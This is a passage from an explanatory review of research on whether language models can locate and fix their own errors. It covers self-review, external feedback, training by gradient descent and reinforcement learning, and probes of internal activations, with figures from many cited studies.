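One possible reason for these failures is that models can't tell where they went wrong. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions by Google's PaLM 2 and marked the first mistake, if any, in each. In one, the model dropped "hypochlorite" while sorting four words alphabetically. People without special training agreed almost perfectly about where such mistakes were. GPT-4, the best of five models, correctly located the mistake or said there was none in only 52.9% of cases.

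The researchers then gave PaLM 2 the location of the first mistake in its own solutions. It went back to that step, wrote a different one and continued from there. This fixed between 18% and 44% of its wrong answers, depending on the task. Restarting from a randomly chosen step fixed between 5% and 22%. Some of the repairs therefore came from trying again, but being given the location also helped.

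Most of the models asked to find mistakes were reading PaLM 2's work, so their failures provide little evidence about introspection. PaLM 2 was reading its own work, and it located the mistake correctly in at most 24.7% of cases. A much smaller model, trained to find mistakes in other tasks, did better than PaLM 2 on four of the five tasks. If PaLM 2 had privileged access to how it had produced its solutions, it used that access poorly when looking for mistakes.

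Two years later, *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) reported that models still struggled to find the first error in a student's solution, even when they could see a correct solution. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, models looked for the first error in their own wrong solutions and restarted from there. They corrected 34% more of the solutions when these were presented as numbered steps rather than continuous text. Numbering the steps gives the model no information about how it produced them, so part of the difficulty seems to be in reading the text.

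A wrong diagnosis of an error may be worse than no diagnosis. Li asked three models to locate the errors in their own wrong solutions, then gave each model its answer as a hint. GPT-3.5's repair rate fell from 26.8% to 15.5% and Claude 3 Haiku's from 29.1% to 12.8%. Li writes that the hints hurt every model, but DeepSeek-Chat repaired 8 of its 30 errors with hints and 5 without. Li didn't measure how accurate the hints were. If they were often wrong, they may have led the models to rework correct steps.

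### Tasks where checking is easier than solving

More recent models do gain from review on some tasks. Stav and colleagues tested five models without giving them feedback. The table shows the accuracy of three of them before and after review. In the logic puzzles, a model must make each variable true or false so that a formula holds. BBEH is a collection of difficult reasoning problems, and Humanity's Last Exam consists of expert-level questions.

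| Task | Claude Haiku 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.1 | Gemini Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles | 75.6% → 93.6% | 78.6% → 92.7% | 97.0% → 100% |
| BBEH, open-ended | 28.8% → 31.9% | 35.3% → 47.0% | 80.9% → 82.3% |
| BBEH, multiple-choice | 35.0% → 34.5% | 39.0% → 42.8% | 84.0% → 85.1% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, multiple-choice | 11.0% → 13.5% | 13.5% → 20.0% | 34.2% → 35.4% |

Review removed an average of about two-thirds of the errors on the logic puzzles across all five models. These puzzles are hard to solve, but a model can easily check its answer by putting the values into the formula. Stav and colleagues also had two language models rate how easy it is to check answers to each type of BBEH problem. The ratings correlated at 0.65 with the average gain from review.

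Fleming and Daw's model of two signals offers an explanation. Checking a solution to a logic puzzle is a different calculation from finding one, so the two tend to fail on different occasions. Checking a film recommendation mostly means making the same judgment again, and review brought little or no gain on such tasks. This fits the weak claim, but checking a puzzle solution requires only the puzzle and the written answer, so it involves rereading and no introspection.

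A model asked to review its answer may also simply replace it. In the word game Codenames, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to give a one-word clue that would lead a partner to certain target words. When asked to reconsider, it changed its clue in about 99% of turns, and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. Since it replaced nearly every clue, it can't have been using much information about which ones were bad.

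Some gains from self-correction may come from extra reasoning. In *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, two methods of review raised average accuracy on GSM8K from 86.5% to about 92%, but so did telling the models to reason step by step from the start. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, step-by-step reasoning didn't help, while repeated self-criticism raised accuracy from 18.6% to 40.7%. This is weaker evidence for review than the size of the gain suggests, because GPQA questions normally have four options and guessing would score 25%. The first attempts scored lower than that, so they probably had some problem besides lack of knowledge.

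Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, reports a similar case among 29 open models. Llama 3.1 8B improved from 17.4% to 43.0% on GSM8K after review. But the same model scored 81.6% on its first attempt in *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, so the review may only have made up for an unusually low first score.

### How a good model can lose by checking

Zhang gives a formula for the effect of review on accuracy:

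change in accuracy = (1 − *a*)*r* − *ah*

Review raises a model's accuracy only if *a* is below *r*/(*r* + *h*), where *a* is the model's accuracy on the first attempt, *r* is the share of its wrong answers that review corrects, and *h* is the share of its right answers that review makes wrong.

Phi-4-reasoning-plus, for example, got 1,220 of 1,319 GSM8K problems right at first. Review repaired 27 of its 99 wrong answers (27%) and spoiled 31 of the right ones (2.5%). It was therefore about ten times as likely to repair a wrong answer as to spoil a right one, yet it ended up with four fewer right answers. With these rates, review helps only a model whose accuracy is below about 91.5%, and this model started at 92.5%. (About half of its first attempts ran out of room before the reasoning was complete, so the rates might be different with a larger allowance.)

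A model that loses accuracy overall may therefore still have an error signal, but one too weak for the number of right answers at risk. Zhang found that review lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on yes-or-no questions about a passage, 10 of 28 on GSM8K, and 9 of 26 on questions about cause and effect. The wording of the request also matters. In a separate comparison on the yes-or-no questions, all five versions of the request lowered average accuracy, and the more forceful ones made more right answers wrong than wrong answers right.

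Accurate models are even less likely to benefit from self-correction if the errors they make are harder to fix. Li found that DeepSeek-Chat, which solved 94% of the problems, repaired only 16.7% of its errors, a smaller share than GPT-3.5 or Claude 3 Haiku, which solved far fewer problems. Li's explanation is that strong models rarely make arithmetic mistakes, so most of their remaining errors come from misreading the problem or planning the solution incorrectly.

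This is plausible, but the evidence is weak. DeepSeek's rate is based on 5 repairs in 30 errors, and its 95% confidence interval, 6% to 35%, contains the rates of both other models. The study also relies on the models to classify their own errors as slips or faulty plans, even though it is testing whether they understand those errors.

Li's results for repeated review fit the explanation somewhat better. With up to three rounds, GPT-3.5 repaired 68% of its errors and Claude 61%. These rates are close to the 61% and 64% expected from three independent attempts, each with the same chance of success as a single review. DeepSeek repaired only 20%, compared with an expected 42%, so it seems to have kept running into the same difficulties. Longer reasoning within a single review doesn't necessarily help either. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) reports that in small models, beyond some point, longer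 reasoning during self-correction is associated with lower accuracy, though hard problems could cause both the longer reasoning and the errors.

Zhang also tested a small program that used features of the first answer, such as the model's confidence, to predict whether a review would help, and requested one only when it would. On the yes-or-no questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 80.8% at first, 72.3% when it reviewed every answer and 86.0% when it reviewed only the answers the program selected. Zhang treats these results as exploratory, and for some other models the program blocked revisions that would have helped. Still, Qwen's first answers apparently contained information about which of them were worth reviewing, and the model didn't use it when it reviewed them all.

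### The self-correction blind spot

Models sometimes fail to correct an error in their own output that they can correct in a user's message. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested 14 open models by placing the same error either in the user's message or at the start of the model's reply, as if the model had just written it. In one example, the user asked for the sum of 1 and 1, and the error was the answer 3. The model corrected the error when the user made it, but when "The answer is 3" was in its own reply, the model ended the reply without correcting it.

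Tsui defines the self-correction blind spot as

1 − (accuracy after the model's "own" error) / (accuracy after the user's error)

The average blind spot was 64.5% across three sets of problems, ranging from trivial questions to competition mathematics. This figure is the relative drop in accuracy when the error is the model's own rather than a user's, not the share of errors that models missed. For example, a model that reached the right answer 80% of the time after a user's error and 28.4% of the time after its own would have a blind spot of this size.

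Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. With its reasoning mode off, Qwen3-14B recovered from 11.7% of the errors in its own reply. Adding "Wait" raised this to 86.8%, slightly above its rate with reasoning on. The word doesn't indicate where the error is or what caused it, so the model must already have had the information it needed to fix most of these errors.

But the two conditions differ in where the error appears as well as in whose error it is. A model that has just stated an answer is usually at the end of its reply, while a model responding to a user's message is starting a new one. Some models may have failed to correct themselves because they stopped writing, and adding "Wait" makes stopping unlikely. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the effect of the speaker's role from that of the error's position in the conversation.

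Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) partly avoid this problem in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* by planting errors in unfinished solutions, so every model had to keep writing. DeepSeek-R1 still solved 89.3% of GSM8K problems, compared with 96.4% without planted errors. Llama 3.3 70B fell from 96.4% to 43.1%, and the three smallest models fell to about 10%, so failing to stop and check is not the whole problem.

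The researchers also varied whether the partial solution in the model's reply had been written by that model or by another one. For most models, this made little difference. Llama 3.3 70B, for instance, solved 43.1% of the problems after its own text and 46.4% after another model's. The exception was QwQ, an early reasoning model, which solved 66.4% after its own text and only 24.0% after the other model's, apparently because the unfamiliar style led it to check its work less than usual. On the whole, models seem to respond more to where a text appears in the conversation than to whether they wrote it.

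Tsui traces the blind spot to training. In ordinary collections of training conversations, the typical example contains no words such as "Wait" or "However" that mark a change of mind, because people prefer to write and reward polished answers. In two collections written by reasoning models, the typical example contains 30 such words in one and 170 in the other. When Tsui trained Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples from one of these two collections, its blind spot shrank by 76%. The test problems were mostly mathematical, but over 98% of the training examples weren't, so the model probably learned a general habit of reconsidering rather than new mathematics. Models already trained to reason had little or no blind spot, which suggests that the problem is much smaller in current models that reason before they answer.

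### Changing only the label

In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether the speaker's role matters. They planted a false claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, in a model's reasoning and kept the problems where the model continued for two turns without correcting it. They then told the model to check its reasoning and name any wrong result. In some conditions, they first repeated the claim word for word as a message from the user, a result from a calculator or a note from the system's memory.

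The table shows how often the model explicitly rejected the claim. Each row is based on 30 problems.

| Model and task | Claim only in own reasoning | Repeated by user | Repeated as memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, mathematics | 0% | 60% | 87% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, logic | 0% | 93% | 77% |
| Qwen2.5 72B, mathematics | 17% | 43% | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, mathematics | 53% | 93% | 93% |
| gpt-oss-20B, mathematics | 77% | 93% | 93% |

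In 10 of 12 combinations of model and task, at least one of the new labels produced a statistically significant gain, ranging from 23 to 93 percentage points. The exceptions were gpt-oss-20B and one set of logic problems, where the models already rejected most of the claims.

Repeating a claim also draws attention to it, which could help a model locate an error. Chen and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5 72B. Repeating the claim inside the model's own reasoning raised the rejection rate by only 7 points. Repeating it in brackets or under a neutral tag, without indicating who was speaking, raised the rate from 17% to between 33% and 40%, while the memory label raised it to 70%. Drawing attention to the claim therefore explains less than half of the memory label's effect. Warning the model in the prompt that its earlier thoughts might contain errors didn't help, and it rejected the claim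 in only 3% of cases.

The new labels didn't make the final answers significantly more accurate, though with 30 problems the experiment could easily have missed a modest improvement. Models often worked out the right result again without mentioning the false claim, much like the hidden self-corrections that Phan and colleagues observed. Chen and colleagues counted only explicit rejections. The labels clearly affected whether a reader would learn of the error, which matters if another program goes on to use the faulty line.

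In another experiment, the location of the claim did affect the answers. Chen and colleagues took problems that Qwen2.5 72B had solved correctly and planted a false claim either in the model's own reasoning or in a message from elsewhere. The model's final answer adopted the claim 83% of the time when it was in the model's reasoning, and at most 3.3% of the time when it came from outside. But when the model was told to treat the memory containing the claim as true, it adopted the outside claim 70% of the time, so models don't always distrust outside claims.

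### Introspection, knowledge or habit

A lack of introspection poorly explains these failures. The word "Wait" and a new label give the model no information about its internal processing. Relabelling even hides where the claim came from, yet it makes the model more likely to reject the claim, just as people more readily reject their own arguments when they think someone else made them. A habit of building on whatever is already in its own reply explains the model's behavior much better, especially since training on examples of correction weakens that habit.

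But these experiments, like Phan and colleagues' tests, used planted errors. Such errors have no cause inside the model for introspection to reveal, and models often fix them more easily than their own. The experiments may therefore make habit look more important than it is in ordinary use.

Tsui tested natural errors, using mistakes that models had made and left uncorrected. When the same mistakes came from a user, the models caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of them, so they had the knowledge to correct those mistakes but hadn't used it. They missed the other 90% or so whether the mistakes were their own or a user's, which suggests that they couldn't recognise them, at least by reading. Habit therefore prevents some corrections, but probably only a small share.

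In *AhaPro*, Guo, Qin and colleagues (2026) followed the reasoning of eleven models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, on 400 picture puzzles in which the arrangement of images and characters stands for a word or phrase. All eleven models were more accurate in their final answers than in the first answers they considered. Among the models that wrote long chains of thought, Qwen 3.8 Max improved the most, from 50.0% to 58.4%. But when a model's reasoning noted that a clue didn't fit, the model made no real progress afterwards in 33% to 67% of cases, depending on the model.

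Guo and colleagues then stopped two Qwen models at points where they had noticed a conflict but still held a wrong answer. The models continued either with all their earlier reasoning or with only the puzzle and a summary of the evidence and the conflict. Without its earlier reasoning, Qwen 3.8 Max kept its wrong answer in 9.1% of cases instead of 47.7%, but it found the right answer in only 7 of 44 cases instead of 5. Qwen 3.7 Plus also dropped its wrong answers more often, and found the right one in 11 of 60 cases instead of 6. Removing the earlier reasoning therefore made the models more likely to abandon a wrong answer, but they usually replaced it with another wrong one. Starting afresh also caused more errors in cases where the model had been right.

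Giving the models more knowledge made a clearer difference. When Guo and colleagues described what was in the pictures, accuracy rose by 10 to 16 points in the three models they tested. A model that has mistaken one object for another can detect that its answer doesn't fit but still be unable to find the correct one. An accurate report of its reasoning wouldn't help much unless it also showed which object the model had misidentified.

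The gains on logic puzzles count against the strong claim for a related reason. To repair a failed solution, a model needs to see which part of the formula is false, but it doesn't need to know how it made the mistake. The puzzles aren't a clean counterexample, because nobody asked the models to explain their errors, but it is hard to see how an explanation would have helped. It might help more on problems that are as hard to check as to solve, where rereading the answer doesn't test it independently. On those problems, a model would need some other sign that its first attempt was unreliable, and its activations are the obvious place to look.

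## Correction from outside feedback and from training

With external feedback, a model doesn't have to detect its own error. It still has to locate and repair the error, and an accurate diagnosis might help with both. Researchers can measure how much a diagnosis helps by comparing trials where the model is told only whether its answer is correct with trials where it also gets an explanation of the error.

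### What an explanation adds to a verdict

*Self-Reflection in LLM Agents* (Renze and Guven, 2024) reported an early comparison of this kind. Nine models answered 1,000 multiple-choice questions and then retried the ones they had got wrong. In one condition, a model was told only that its first answer was wrong. In others, it was shown the correct answer and wrote notes for its second attempt, and software blanked out the answer before that attempt. The table shows the results for GPT-4, which initially scored 78.6%. The last column is calculated from the accuracy figures.

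| Help before the second attempt | Final accuracy | Errors fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Only the verdict | 82.7% | 19% |
| General advice | 84.0% | 25% |
| Explanation of the error | 87.6% | 42% |
| Step-by-step solution | 92.5% | 65% |
| All notes, with the answer visible | 97.1% | 86% |

When told only that its answer was wrong, GPT-4 did no better than guessing. Questions like these usually have four or five options, so a random guess would fix 20% to 25% of the errors. Adding an explanation more than doubled the share of errors GPT-4 fixed. The benefit varied widely between models: compared with saying only that the answer was wrong, explanations raised Llama 2 70B's accuracy by 17.4 points but did not raise Gemini 1.5 Pro's.

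These explanations are not evidence of introspection. Renze and Guven showed the models a sample explanation for a question that asks for the number of letters in "Ames" multiplied by the number in "Iowa". In it, the writer explains that they knew the city and the state but miscalculated the product. Anyone could write this after comparing the wrong answer with the right one. Renze and Guven also acknowledge that a writer who knows the answer can hardly avoid hinting at it, so the explanations contained more than a diagnosis.

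*More Yap Less Meaning* describes a similar test of newer but small models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. The models saw the right answer, wrote themselves hints and tried again, which raised their accuracy by an average of only 4.4 points. The test had no condition in which the models were told only whether their answer was right. In Renze and Guven's experiment, that information alone added 4 to 11 points, so the small models' hints may have contributed nothing.

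Explanations can also be unnecessary when a model learns from examples of other problems. According to *No Need for Explanations* (2025), models solved hard mathematics problems better after seeing example questions, each with a wrong and a right answer, than when the examples also included explanations of the errors. The models could presumably infer what they needed from the two answers.

### Whose diagnosis works better

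In programming, software can check a model's answer by running tests. Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023), in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, studied models that tried to fix their own faulty programs. Each model received an error message or an input for which its program gave the wrong output, then explained the bug and attempted a repair. To find out how much the explanation mattered, the researchers asked 16 people to explain the bugs in 40 programs by GPT-4. GPT-4 then attempted repairs using either its own explanations or the people's. The table shows how often the repaired programs passed every test.

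| Difficulty of the problem | GPT-4's explanation | A person's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Introductory | 42.6% | 62.2% |
| Interview | 19.3% | 45.7% |
| Competition | 3.7% | 14.7% |
| All | 33.3% | 52.6% |

Olausson and colleagues judged 32 of GPT-4's 80 explanations obviously inaccurate, compared with 7 of the 80 written by people. People also sometimes said they were unsure, which GPT-4 never did. Only two of the people's explanations contained code that GPT-4 could have copied, so the better results with their explanations probably came from better diagnoses. The people also suggested large changes to the program somewhat more often, which may have helped.

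The people had only the task and the code and didn't know how GPT-4 had produced its programs, yet they explained the bugs more accurately than GPT-4 did. Whatever access GPT-4 had to its own processing didn't make up for its weaker programming skills. The experiment is therefore evidence that an accurate diagnosis helps a model correct its errors, but not that introspective access does.

Even with test results, repairing a program wasn't always better than writing a new one. GPT-4 did about 5% better by writing ten programs and repairing each once than by writing 20 programs. When it wrote two programs and repaired each ten times, it did about 3% worse than when it wrote 22 new ones. A faulty program can be so far from a solution that diagnosing it wastes effort.

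### When models don't use good feedback

*Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested stronger models and allowed each up to ten attempts at a problem. After a wrong answer, the model was told only that it was wrong, or it received an analysis of the error written by itself or by GPT-4.1 mini. The model that wrote the analysis could see the right answer, and software masked that answer if it appeared in the text.

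The researchers compared the three kinds of feedback only on Llama models, which did best with GPT-4.1 mini's analysis and worst with the verdict alone. With the analysis, Llama 4 Maverick eventually solved 73.3% of the problems from AIME, a mathematics competition. This was 26.7 percentage points more than with the verdict alone, but only eight more problems, since the competition has 30 a year. On GPQA, the graduate-level science questions, the analysis raised Maverick's score from 85.9% to 96.5%.

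The score of 85.9% shows how badly a model can use even simple feedback. On a question with four options, a model could find the right answer within four attempts by trying each option in turn. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues observed that models often kept choosing the same one or two options on multiple-choice questions, even though they were told each time that the answer was wrong.

Even with better feedback, the best models finished 15 to 25 points below the AIME score they would have reached by using all the accurate feedback they received. The researchers had another model, o4-mini, classify the errors that two versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet still made after ten attempts. On each of four tests, o4-mini attributed 63% to 100% of these errors to Claude's failure to use clear and accurate feedback. Human reviewers agreed with 96% of a sample of its classifications.

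Jiang, Zhang and colleagues call this "feedback resistance", but some of it may be a lack of skill. Both Claude models learned to multiply five-digit numbers almost perfectly with feedback, but no model got more than 20% right when multiplying under the unfamiliar rules of base 16. A model told exactly which step is wrong may still be unable to do that step correctly. The researchers found no link between a model's confidence in its first answer and its failure to improve. Forcing models to discard answers already tried helped, but it didn't close the gap.

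### Exact feedback on word counts

Feedback that a model writes can be vague or wrong. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) avoided this by using tasks in which software can list every remaining fault. In one task, a model had to write a text that had an exact number of words and included certain phrases. After each draft, the software reported which phrases were missing and how many words the model should add or remove. Other tasks restricted which words a text could contain, where they appeared or how long each sentence was.

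Nineteen models could revise each text up to eight times. Their average success rates ranged from 17.4% for Qwen3 1.7B to 99.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with Claude Opus 5 at 99.0%. Size alone didn't explain the differences, since Llama 3.1 8B succeeded 75.8% of the time and the much larger Qwen3 32B only 56.0%. Some models hardly responded to feedback from the software. When it called for anything from removing 10 words to adding 20, Qwen3 30B-A3B's typical edit left the word count unchanged.

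Some models also revised each other's drafts, which gives a rough test of whether having written a text helps a model revise it. The table shows how often four models reached the exact length and included all the required phrases.

| Model | Revising its own drafts | Revising another model's drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.2% | 81.2% to 85.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 25.4% | 33.8% |
| Qwen3 14B | 15.8% | 17.1% |
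| GLM-4 9B | 8.3% | 12.9% |

All four models did at least slightly better with drafts they hadn't written. If a model had useful access to how it had produced a draft, it should have done better with its own. Llama did better with the others' drafts and the others did better with Llama's, so the result isn't due to one model's drafts being easier for everyone. But the feedback was already complete, so introspection had little to add. It might help more when a model knows only that something is wrong.

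Models repeated an earlier draft exactly in 84.8% of failed runs in the word-count task and 90.2% in the task that combined several restrictions. In cases where a model was repeating itself, the researchers removed the earlier conversation, leaving only the task, the current draft and the feedback. In the word-count task, Llama 3.1 8B then escaped the repetition on its next attempt 42 percentage points more often, but its final success rate rose by only 11 points, to 21.7%. Similarly, Guo and colleagues found that models working on picture puzzles without their earlier reasoning dropped wrong answers but seldom found the right ones.

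An exact description of what is wrong with an output is therefore not enough for a model to correct it. The strongest models' near-perfect results suggest that the remaining obstacle on tasks like these is a lack of skill, which later models have largely overcome.

### Explanations of compilers and training runs

A model can also improve something while being wrong about why its change worked. In *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, Chacón Sartori (2026) describes two sets of experiments in which a model repeatedly chose a change, explained why it should help, and saw the result.

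In one set, the model tried to make programs run faster by changing the instructions to a compiler, the software that translates a program into code the processor can run. In the other, it adjusted the settings for training a neural network, such as the size of each training step. Chacón Sartori counted an explanation as correct if the measurement in it changed as the model had predicted.

| Task | Changes that helped | Explanations that matched |
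|---|---|---|
| Compiler instructions | 72% | 41% |
| Training settings | 60% | 90% |

If both compiler figures cover the same attempts, at least 31% of the attempts succeeded with an explanation that didn't match. In one case, the model recommended processing several numbers at once, with the explanation that the processor would then find the data it needed in its fast memory more often. The program ran up to 1.3% faster, but the processor still failed to find data there about 22.2% of the time, so something else must have caused the improvement.

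The opposite happened with the training settings, where the model identified the cause of a problem but chose a poor remedy. It correctly recognised that a change of training method had made the training unstable. It responded by limiting the size of each update, and the network's error on test data rose from 0.77 to 1.17.

Chacón Sartori suggests that the difference depends on what the model could observe. Measurements of a processor give only indirect evidence of what happens inside it, while a training run shows its errors directly. That is plausible, but the two tasks also differ in other ways, including the number of options and how much advice about them the model's training data contains. The scoring is also imperfect because a measurement can change by coincidence. A success rate of 72% would be less impressive if randomly chosen compiler instructions often helped too.

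These explanations concern the processor and the training run, not the model's own processing, so the experiments don't directly test any claim about introspection. They do show that a successful change can come with a mistaken explanation. Similarly, Maier's participants solved their problem by swinging the cord like a pendulum but were wrong about which cue had helped them.

### How training assigns blame

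Unlike feedback in a conversation, training can make a correction last. It usually uses gradient descent, which adjusts each weight in the direction that reduces the error.

A network with only two weights, *a* and *b*, is enough to show how this works. The network multiplies its input by *a* and then multiplies the result by *b*. If the input is 2, *a* is 3 and *b* is 0.5, the intermediate value is 6 and the output is 3. Suppose the right output is 5. The training algorithm measures the error with a quantity called the loss, for example

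*L* = ½(output − target)² = ½(3 − 5)² = 2

It then calculates how quickly the loss would change if each weight changed slightly:

- For *b*, the rate is (output − target) × intermediate value = −2 × 6 = −12.
- For *a*, the rate is (output − target) × *b* × input = −2 × 0.5 × 2 = −2.

Both rates are negative, so increasing either weight would reduce the loss. The algorithm changes *b* six times as much as *a* because a small change in *b* has six times the effect. With a step size of 0.01, it raises *b* to 0.62 and *a* to 3.02. The output becomes about 3.74, and the loss falls from 2 to about 0.79. In a large network, an algorithm called backpropagation calculates these rates for every weight by working backwards from the output, one layer at a time.

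Training can correct a network's errors without the network reporting anything about itself. Claude 3.5 Haiku presumably learned its unusual method of addition through training, yet it described that method incorrectly. If training counts as self-correction, it is strong evidence against the strong claim that self-correction requires introspective access. A defender of the claim could object that the training algorithm corrects the model, as an editor corrects a manuscript, and that the model therefore isn't correcting itself.

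Gradient descent does depend on accurate information about the inside of the network, such as the intermediate value of 6, which a reader of the output wouldn't have. Without this information, an algorithm could change one weight at a time and see whether the output improved, but a network with a billion weights would need about a billion runs to get what backpropagation provides with the computation of a few. This loosely supports the claim that introspective access is useful, although the training software has the access and the model doesn't. The information is also narrower than an explanation, since the figure of −12 shows which way to change *b* but not how *b* came to be too small.

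### Learning to correct by reinforcement

Reinforcement learning needs only a score for each attempt, whereas training a model to predict text requires a right answer for every token. In a common version of reinforcement learning, the model attempts the same problem several times and a program checks the final answers. The algorithm then makes the text of above-average attempts more likely and that of below-average attempts less likely.

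Suppose a model attempts the pencil problem eight times and gets it right twice. A right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, so the average is 0.25. The algorithm makes the two successful attempts more likely, in proportion to 0.75, and the six others less likely, in proportion to 0.25. If both successful attempts included a rough estimate that exposed a mistake, the model becomes more likely to make such estimates. Nobody has to point out or explain the mistake, and the model doesn't have to know why it made it.

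*Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (Wu, Kapur and colleagues, 2025) notes that self-correction emerges in the chains of thought of reasoning models trained with reinforcement learning. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) describes SCoRe, a 2024 method that trains correction more directly by having a model practise over several turns on solutions it has generated itself. SCoRe's developers found that imitating written examples of correction worked less well, partly because the errors in the examples differed from those the model made.

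### Planted errors in training text

Wu and colleagues tested whether a method that takes less compute could replace reinforcement learning. They trained three small models on written solutions to four-digit multiplication problems and 4 × 4 Sudoku puzzles. A fifth of the solutions contained between one and four planted errors, each followed by "Ah! I made a mistake" and the correct step. The models learned to produce the admission and the correction, but the training didn't reward them for producing the error.

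The researchers then gave the models partial solutions that ended in an error. Some errors were planted, and others were natural errors made by a version of the same model trained only on correct solutions. The table shows how often the models noticed each kind.

| Model and task | Planted errors noticed | Natural errors noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, multiplication | 100% | 78% |
| Gemma 3, multiplication | 83% | 20% |
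| Qwen2.5, Sudoku | 94% | 8% |

The models often detected errors without fixing them. In multiplication, Qwen2.5 fixed 99% of planted errors but only 40% of natural ones. It sometimes flagged a mistake and then repeated the same wrong step. Overall, the training raised accuracy by less than five points in multiplication. In Sudoku, it raised the accuracy of two models by about ten points but did not raise the third's.

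The planted errors weren't obviously unrealistic. For at least 95% of the natural multiplication errors the researchers examined, the program that planted errors produced an exact match within 10,000 tries. But the planted and natural errors occurred at different points. As in Phan and colleagues' experiments, the planted ones probably often fell on steps the model could easily do, and the natural ones on steps it tended to get wrong. This would explain why the models repeated steps they had just called wrong, and it fits the weak claim, since repeating a faulty calculation is not an independent check.

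Tsui's training on examples of correction seems to have worked much better, but Tsui measured its effect on planted errors. Wu and colleagues argue that their results help explain the success of reinforcement learning, in which models practise on their own errors. But they didn't train any models that way, so they haven't shown that it would do better on these tasks.

### Explaining errors during training

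*Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* compares training with and without explanations of errors. Seven models first learned to prefer correct steps over incorrect ones in mathematical solutions, then to correct a wrong step instead of building on it. In one version, a short phrase flagged the error before the correction, and the other version added an explanation by GPT-4o after the flag.

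The second stage of training used this loss:

*L* = −log σ(β(Δ₊ − Δ₋))

Here Δ₊ is how much training has raised the log probability of the text that corrects the error, and Δ₋ is the same for the text that ignores it. The function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and β scales the difference between Δ₊ and Δ₋. Before training, both changes are zero and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. The loss falls as training makes correcting the error more likely relative to ignoring it.

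The table shows the average gain in accuracy over the original models, in percentage points. MATH500 comes from MATH, a collection of competition problems.

| Training | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Preference for correct steps only | 0.90 | 0.31 |
| With flagged corrections | 1.11 | 0.69 |
| With flags and explanations | 1.36 | 0.87 |

Explanations of the errors added about a quarter of a point on MATH and less on GSM8K. This weakly supports the value of a diagnosis but doesn't support the value of introspection, because another model wrote the explanations from the text. All seven models trained on the same collection of errors, so most of the errors can't have been their own, which may have limited the gains.

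In one example, a model trained with explanations had to calculate what share of a custodian's working day goes on cleaning classrooms. The custodian has 20 hours of cleaning to do in five eight-hour days, so the answer is 50%. The model divided 20 by 8, got 250% and identified this as impossible. It first attributed the error to multiplying by 100, although that step was correct, and later found that it had used the hours of one day instead of five. Before the training, the model had also identified the figure as impossible but kept repeating the same calculation. The false diagnosis delayed the correction but did not prevent it, because the answer was still impossible and the model continued to search for the error.

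### Training without an error signal

Training can't correct errors unless something distinguishes better outputs from worse ones. If all eight attempts at the pencil problem fail, each has exactly the average score, so the algorithm doesn't strengthen or weaken any of them. If the answer key is wrong, gradient descent will compute each weight's contribution to the measured error just as precisely, but the updates will teach the model the wrong answer.

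Training a model on its own unchecked answers also doesn't improve it on average. Suppose it answers 286 with probability 0.7 and 186 with probability 0.3. Training on 286 raises the model's internal score for 286 in proportion to 0.3, and training on 186 lowers that same score in proportion to 0.7. The average change is 0.7 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.7 = 0. Chance can shift the model either way, but there is no consistent shift towards the right answer, just as replacing every answer with a fresh attempt leaves accuracy the same on average.

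The training signal can also come from the model's own answers. Training could reward whichever answer the model gives most often, on the assumption that it is probably right. Here that answer is 286, which is correct, so the model would improve. But if the model usually forgot to carry the 1, its most common answer would be 186, and the same training would make the mistake more frequent.

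## Error signals measured and altered inside models

Even without outside feedback, a model's activations may contain some sign that its answer is wrong. Researchers can look for this sign with a probe, then alter the activations to test whether the model uses it.

### A model that checks its trivia answers

Kumaran and colleagues looked for the second signal in Fleming and Daw's model, one that can disagree with the answer already given. They put 7,227 trivia questions to Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, in three stages:

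1. Gemma answered in a few words, without reasoning, and chose one of ten confidence levels, from "No chance" to "Almost certain".
2. In a new prompt, Gemma saw the question and its own answer, and judged whether the answer was correct.
3. Gemma saw its verdict as well and answered the question again.

Gemma's accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%. It approved 98% of its right answers but also 68% of its wrong ones. It changed 97% of the wrong answers it had rejected and 27% of those it had approved. In both groups, about a third of the changed answers were right. The verdict therefore predicted whether Gemma would change a wrong answer, but not whether the new answer would be right.

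Random sampling can't explain the gain, because the software always picked the most likely token. But the gain may have come from longer reasoning rather than an error signal. The first prompt didn't allow reasoning, while Gemma's second answers were typically longer and often included some. The experiment also had no condition in which Gemma answered a second time without seeing its first answer.

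### What the activations predict

The researchers recorded Gemma's activations at the line break just after the answer in the second prompt. A language model processes text in order, so these activations can reflect the question and the answer but not the later request to check the answer. The researchers then used a probe on the activations to predict whether Gemma would approve the answer.

The table compares the probe with other predictors. Each score is the probability that the predictor ranks a randomly chosen approved answer above a randomly chosen rejected one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

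| Used to predict Gemma's verdict | All answers | Wrong answers only |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of the answer's tokens | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Best combination of measures other than activations | 0.91 | 0.72 |
| Probe at the line break | 0.99 | 0.96 |

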